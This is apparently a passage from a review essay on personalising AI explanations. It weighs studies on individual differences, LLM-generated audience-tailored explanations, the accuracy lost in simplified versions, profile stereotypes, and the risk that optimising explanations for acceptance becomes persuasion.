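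In the puzzle and speed-dating experiments by Cohen, Ahn and their colleagues, everyone answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the results can't show whether committing first made people more discerning or just more attached to their own answers. A comparison group that saw the AI's answer immediately would show which it was.

Committing first also takes time, which an operator with 12 seconds may not have. It makes little sense to ask people to commit on a whole task when they gave it to an agent to avoid doing it themselves. But an interface could ask for a commitment on one part, such as which days the aquarium family expects to visit.

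## Adapting explanations to individuals

An interface could also adapt its explanations to each person. Two credit managers with the same training who are reviewing the same application may still differ in age, personality or patience with long texts. A system with this information could give one of them a paragraph and the other a chart. This takes more work than writing one version for each role, because somebody has to measure how people differ and test more versions.

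### When tailoring is worth the effort

Arguments for tailoring explanations to individuals often mix three claims:

- People differ in which explanation they prefer.
- People differ in how much an explanation helps them.
- Giving each person a suitable version works better than giving everybody the best single version.

Adapting explanations to individuals is worth the effort only if it works better than giving everyone the best single version. It may not, even if people differ a great deal in what they like and what helps them. Suppose half of a system's users enjoy reading explanations and half avoid them. The table shows invented percentages of correct decisions in two cases.

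| Case | Readers | Long explanation | Short explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version is best for all | Keen | 80% | 70% |
| One version is best for all | Reluctant | 65% | 60% |
| Each group needs its own | Keen | 80% | 70% |
| Each group needs its own | Reluctant | 55% | 65% |

In the first case, the long explanation helps keen readers twice as much as reluctant ones, but it helps both groups, so everybody should get it, even reluctant readers who would prefer the short one. In the second case, giving everyone the same version, long or short, would lead to 67.5 percent correct decisions, and giving each group the version that suits it would lead to 72.5 percent. This 5-point gain assumes that the system identifies every reader's group correctly. If it is right about three readers in four, the gain falls to 2.5 points, and if it guesses, there is no gain.

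If the expertise reversal effect holds for AI explanations, the version that works best for novices would not be the best one for experts. Few studies test two versions on both kinds of reader, so researchers would rarely detect this pattern.

### What people like and what helps them choose

Plenty of evidence shows that people differ in which explanations they prefer, and *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) reviews several examples. Kouki and colleagues found that people's preferences among explanations of recommendations varied with their neuroticism. Millecamp and colleagues found that people with little musical expertise preferred explanations of song recommendations in text alone, while people less open to new experiences preferred text with graphs.

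People may still choose badly with an explanation they like. In four studies of films and cameras, published in 2012, Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff tailored short descriptions of items to the features each person cared about. They compared each person's rating of an item after reading the explanation with their rating after learning more about it. Personalised explanations could make people more satisfied, but they made people worse at judging the items in advance. One possible reason is that someone who reads only about a favourite actor doesn't learn that the film's plot is weak.

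Research on recommender systems has also produced the largest collection of results on individual differences. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (Wardatzky, Inel et al., 2024) surveyed 124 papers containing 158 user studies. Researchers recorded participants' ages in 114 of the studies, but only four studies analysed whether age made a difference. Across all characteristics, the survey found 165 results on whether the effect of explanations depended on the reader, and slightly under half reported that it did.

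If readers' characteristics never mattered, only about 8 of 165 tests would be significant by chance at the usual 5 percent level, so some of these differences are probably real. But researchers are more likely to report a difference than its absence, and many of the results come from the same few papers. The results also conflict. Seven showed a difference between readers in whether explanations helped them make good decisions, and eight did not. Wardatzky and colleagues could not combine the results statistically because the studies measured different things in different ways. Participants were also mostly well educated and between 20 and 40 years old on average, so the studies left out many people who might need a different explanation.

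### One kind of explanation and 149 readers

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, studied whether a person's characteristics predict how well they understand an AI system that provides explanations. They gave 149 people 20 minutes to check a filter that labelled internet comments as toxic or non-toxic, and to suggest changes to its labels. For each comment, the screen highlighted the ten words that had most influenced the label and showed their weights in a bar chart. In one comment about political correctness, "bastard" had a weight of 0.829 and the next word, "perfectly", had 0.030. Participants then answered 12 questions about how the filter worked, worth up to 15 points in total.

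The researchers compared the scores with age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits. Only age and openness to new ideas predicted the scores, with older people and more open people scoring lower. On average, someone 20 years older would score about 1.3 points lower. Age and the five traits together accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in scores. The result for openness is doubtful, because the personality questionnaire had only two questions for each trait and is known to be less reliable for openness.

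People's ratings of how well they understood the filter barely correlated with their scores (0.014). A system that asked users which explanation they understood best could therefore choose the wrong one for many of them.

Nimmo and colleagues conclude that ordinary users may be more alike than different, and suggest that researchers concentrate on larger groups, such as data scientists and regulators. Their results are a good reason not to use gender or most of these traits to predict who will understand an explanation. But everyone saw the same kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether different people need different ones. For example, conscientious people might learn more from written reasons, and others from a chart. Tailoring would then help, even if both groups got the same average score with the chart.

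The result for age also doesn't establish whether explanations should be adapted to individuals. If a clearer chart helped both older and younger people, everyone should get it, and older people wouldn't need their own version.

### Explanations that open without a request

An experiment by Bahel and colleagues seems to support tailoring explanations. They used a tutoring program that teaches students an algorithm for problems in which a set of choices must satisfy several rules. The program offers hints and explains, in up to six pages, why and how it chose each one. The researchers recruited only students who scored below the median on both conscientiousness and need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking).

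One group had to click a button to see an explanation. For the other group, the explanation's first page opened automatically beside each hint, and students who tried to close the explanation within 27 seconds saw a message encouraging them to keep reading. The table shows the results. Learning gain is the improvement from the pre-test to the post-test divided by the largest possible improvement, so a student who went from 10 to 16 points out of 20 would have a gain of 0.6.

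| | Explanation on request | Explanation opens automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 16 | 20 |
| Students who read beyond the first page | 3 | 14 |
| Time looking at explanations, per hint | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
| Average learning gain | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The averages for time and learning exclude a few students who were outliers or had missing eye-tracking data. The automatic opening probably accounts for most of the extra reading, since seven of the ten students who saw the message dismissed it.

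The difference in learning is very large, with an effect size of 2.88. Opening a page automatically seems unlikely to have that much effect, and part of the difference may come from an unusually weak comparison group. In an earlier study of the same program, *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019), students who had no explanations gained 0.45 on average, more than twice as much as the students who could request them in 2024. Some of this gap could be because the earlier students had not been selected for low scores on the two traits. More reading also may not fully explain the better learning, because the two students in the comparison group who read by far the most learned very little.

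Even if the effect is real, every student in the experiment had low scores on both traits, so the results can't show whether automatic explanations suit these students in particular or are a better default for everyone. If they are better for everyone, the program should open them for all students, and tailoring them with a personality test is unnecessary.

One reply to Bahel and colleagues comes from the earlier study, which compared 24 students who had opened explanations with 17 who had none. Overall, the two groups learned almost the same amount (gains of 0.49 and 0.45), but less conscientious students tended to learn more with explanations and highly conscientious students tended to learn less (p = 0.035). If this is right, opening explanations for everybody would help some students and hold others back, as in the case where each group needs its own version.

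That is the right kind of evidence, but it is weak. Conati and colleagues tested several characteristics one at a time, so one result with a p-value of 0.035 could easily be chance. They also left out six students who could have opened an explanation but never did, while similar students presumably remained in the group without explanations, so the two groups were not quite comparable. The study compared having explanations with having none, so it did not test whether they should open automatically or on request. A direct test would assign students with high and low conscientiousness scores to both versions. Tailoring would be justified if the less conscientious students learned more when explanations opened automatically and the others learned more when they had to ask.

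Bahel's results are compatible with Nimmo's. Nimmo and colleagues did not measure need for cognition, and their participants could see the explanation without clicking anything, so reluctance to open explanations could not have affected their scores. Both findings are consistent with a simple policy of showing everyone a short explanation and improving it until most people understand it.

That policy may bother some students. In the 2024 study, students tended to rate the automatic explanations as more distracting and confusing than the ones on request, although the differences were not significant. Two students complained that the hints and explanations appeared too often. Bahel and colleagues suggest tracking whether a student still looks at the first page and going back to explanations on request if attention declines. The program would then adapt to the student's behavior without measuring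 personality.

### How language models write for different readers

Language models have made it cheap to produce several versions of an explanation. The more careful systems separate the facts of the case from the wording. In the invented case of Ana, whose lender refused her a loan, such a system could work in four steps:

1. It fixes the evidence in a record that the later steps can't change. The record contains the estimated chance of default, the lender's limit and the points that each factor added.
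2. It adds a profile of the reader, for example an applicant with no training in lending who wants to know what to do next.
3. A language model writes the letter from the record and the profile.
4. A second model or a program compares the letter with the record. If the letter states that Ana's income counted against her, the system sends it back for correction.

*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes XstrAI, a system that adapts explanations of diabetes and stroke predictions for patients, clinicians and data scientists. One model plans the explanation, a second writes it, and a third reviews it and can send it back for revision up to twice. In one stroke case, a draft for a patient listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had counted against it. The reviewing model caught the mistake and sent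 the draft back.

A check like this finds differences between the text and the record, but it can't find errors in the record. Ana's file wrongly lists a missed payment, and a letter that repeated this error would pass.

*ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) runs three standard explanation methods on each case, picks one automatically, and has a language model describe the result to an engineer, a subject expert or a non-technical reader. The researchers measured how accurately two of the three methods described the prediction model, but that measurement doesn't cover the language model's text.

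*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) presents COMPASS, which explains plans for teams of robots and people. It uses the reader's profile, along with estimates of their attention and understanding, to choose the tone, format and level of detail that the reader is most likely to accept. In the researchers' demonstration, an AI expert who logs in after a long working day gets a short list of bullet points instead of a detailed one. The researchers assumed the attention estimates because they had not built a way to measure attention.

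### Whether the versions suit their readers

A first check on an adapted explanation is whether people can tell whom it is for. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 answer 400 "why" questions for readers with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Raters who didn't know the intended level identified it for 50 percent of the answers, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. They thought most of the answers were for high-school readers. For 40 questions, the researchers also collected answers from the web, and raters identified the intended level for 79 percent of those.

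That comparison favours the human texts, because the simple answers came from a forum for simple explanations and the advanced ones from research papers. The model was also an early version of GPT-4, and current models may do better. In a second, more relevant study, people judged whether the answers suited their own needs, and found GPT-4's about 20 percent less suitable on average than those from the web.

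Vázquez and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 with 72 explanations by a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five academics with a computer science background guessed whether each explanation was for an AI expert, an expert in the subject or a non-expert. They were right about 49.8 percent of the explanations for a construction project and 62.4 percent of those for a farm. Explanations for non-experts were especially hard to recognise. In the farm case, the academics identified only 23.3 percent of them, fewer than they would have by choosing at random.

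The design of the test accounts for some of the apparent failure to tailor behind the 49.8 percent figure. The researchers generated every combination of reader, tone, detail and format, so some explanations for non-experts had instructions to be long, formal and technical. A rater could reasonably take one of those for an expert's version. Still, the result suggests that naming the reader in the instructions has a limited effect when the other instructions conflict with it.

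In another part of the study, 32 people rated the detail, tone and format of an explanation written for their profile. They then chose what they preferred for each, and rated a new explanation that followed their choices. For the construction project, 40 of the 96 ratings rose, 26 stayed the same and 30 fell, even though people had asked for the changes themselves. Most participants reported that the new explanation improved their understanding, but it was also the second one they had read of the same plan. Nobody received a second explanation that ignored their choices, so the study can't show how much the tailoring contributed.

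Language models are much better than people at recognising a text's intended reader, or at least more consistent. Three models assigned every one of XstrAI's texts to the right audience. But a text clearly meant for patients may still not be useful to them. Musicco and colleagues asked 15 people, five for each audience, to rate texts written for their own group. On a scale from 1 to 5, clinicians rated usefulness at 4.3 and trust at 4.1, while the people who stood in for patients gave 3.5 and 3.0. Nobody saw a text written for another audience or a single version for everyone, so the survey can't show that tailoring helped.

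A language model imitating the readers gave ProfileXAI average satisfaction scores between about 3.5 and 4.1 out of 5. When the model imitates a non-technical reader, its ratings can only reflect its representation of such a person, which may contain the same errors that shaped the text. Corrales and colleagues plan to repeat the ratings with people.

### Accuracy lost in translation

The most readable version of an explanation can also be the least accurate. Musicco and colleagues measured how often a text preserved the direction of each factor, meaning whether it had raised or lowered the predicted risk. When a language model extracted the directions from the texts, XstrAI's versions for clinicians and data scientists scored 1.000, but its version for patients scored 0.698, despite the system's planning and reviewing steps. Much simpler systems, which just told a model that it was writing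 for a patient, scored about 0.99. The score doesn't show how many of the lost directions were reversed and how many were left vague.

The three language models that compared the finished texts still ranked XstrAI's version for patients above those of all the other systems. They apparently favored texts that looked suitable for patients, and readers are likely to do the same, because people readily trust fluent explanations.

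XstrAI also reorders the reasons it gives patients. It moves factors that a patient could influence, such as body mass index, up by 0.6 places on average and moves factors such as age down. This helps patients decide what to do about their health, but it misleads them about what determined the prediction. In Ana's letter, the same policy might put her debts first, since she can pay them off, and the missed payment below them. She would then be less likely to check the missed payment, which is the one entry that is wrong. A letter could avoid this by listing the reasons in their true order and giving advice separately.

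### Readers as stereotypes

A profile describes a group, so a system that relies on it will be wrong about many individuals. Age was the strongest predictor Nimmo and colleagues found, and by their figures the average 56-year-old would score about 1.3 points lower than the average 36-year-old. People of the same age typically differ by more than that. If scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen 56-year-old would outscore a randomly chosen 36-year-old more than a third of the time. A system that simplified its explanations for everyone over 50 would therefore needlessly simplify them for many people who understood the original.

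Language models can add stereotypes of their own. Joshi and colleagues found that GPT-4 often added phrases such as "playing in the park" or "other kids" to answers meant for adults who had left school with only an elementary education. The researchers had to tell the model to leave out such phrases and adapt the content instead.

A wrong profile is also hard for the reader to notice, because someone who gets the short version doesn't know what the long version contained. In the COMPASS demonstration, the tired expert gets less detail at the end of the day because the system predicts low attention. If that prediction is wrong, the expert may approve a plan without seeing its weak point. Such errors would be easier to correct if the system showed readers which profile it had chosen and let them switch to another version.

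### Text fitted to persuade

Information about a person can also help a system persuade them. Wardatzky and colleagues describe two examples from recommender systems. Fatahi and colleagues matched the style of persuasion to each person's personality and got people interested in films they had not wanted to watch. Sofia and colleagues used different styles of persuasion to promote songs by new artists, and found that people were not very good at predicting which style would persuade them most. So people may not be able to protect themselves by watching for the arguments they think are most likely to sway them.

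Watching an unwanted film does little harm, but the same technique could lead a credit manager to accept a wrong recommendation, even if nobody intends it. COMPASS records whether readers accept or reject each explanation and adjusts the style of later ones to raise the expected acceptance rate. Vázquez and colleagues treat acceptance as a sign that the explanation suited the reader. But a reader might also accept an explanation because it made a bad plan sound reasonable, and the system would then learn to write more explanations like it.

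A safer approach would be to train the system on cases in which somebody already knows whether the plan is good, so that it favours explanations that lead people to accept good plans and reject bad ones. Such cases are harder to collect than clicks on an "accept" button, but they would also show whether tailored explanations work better than the best single explanation.
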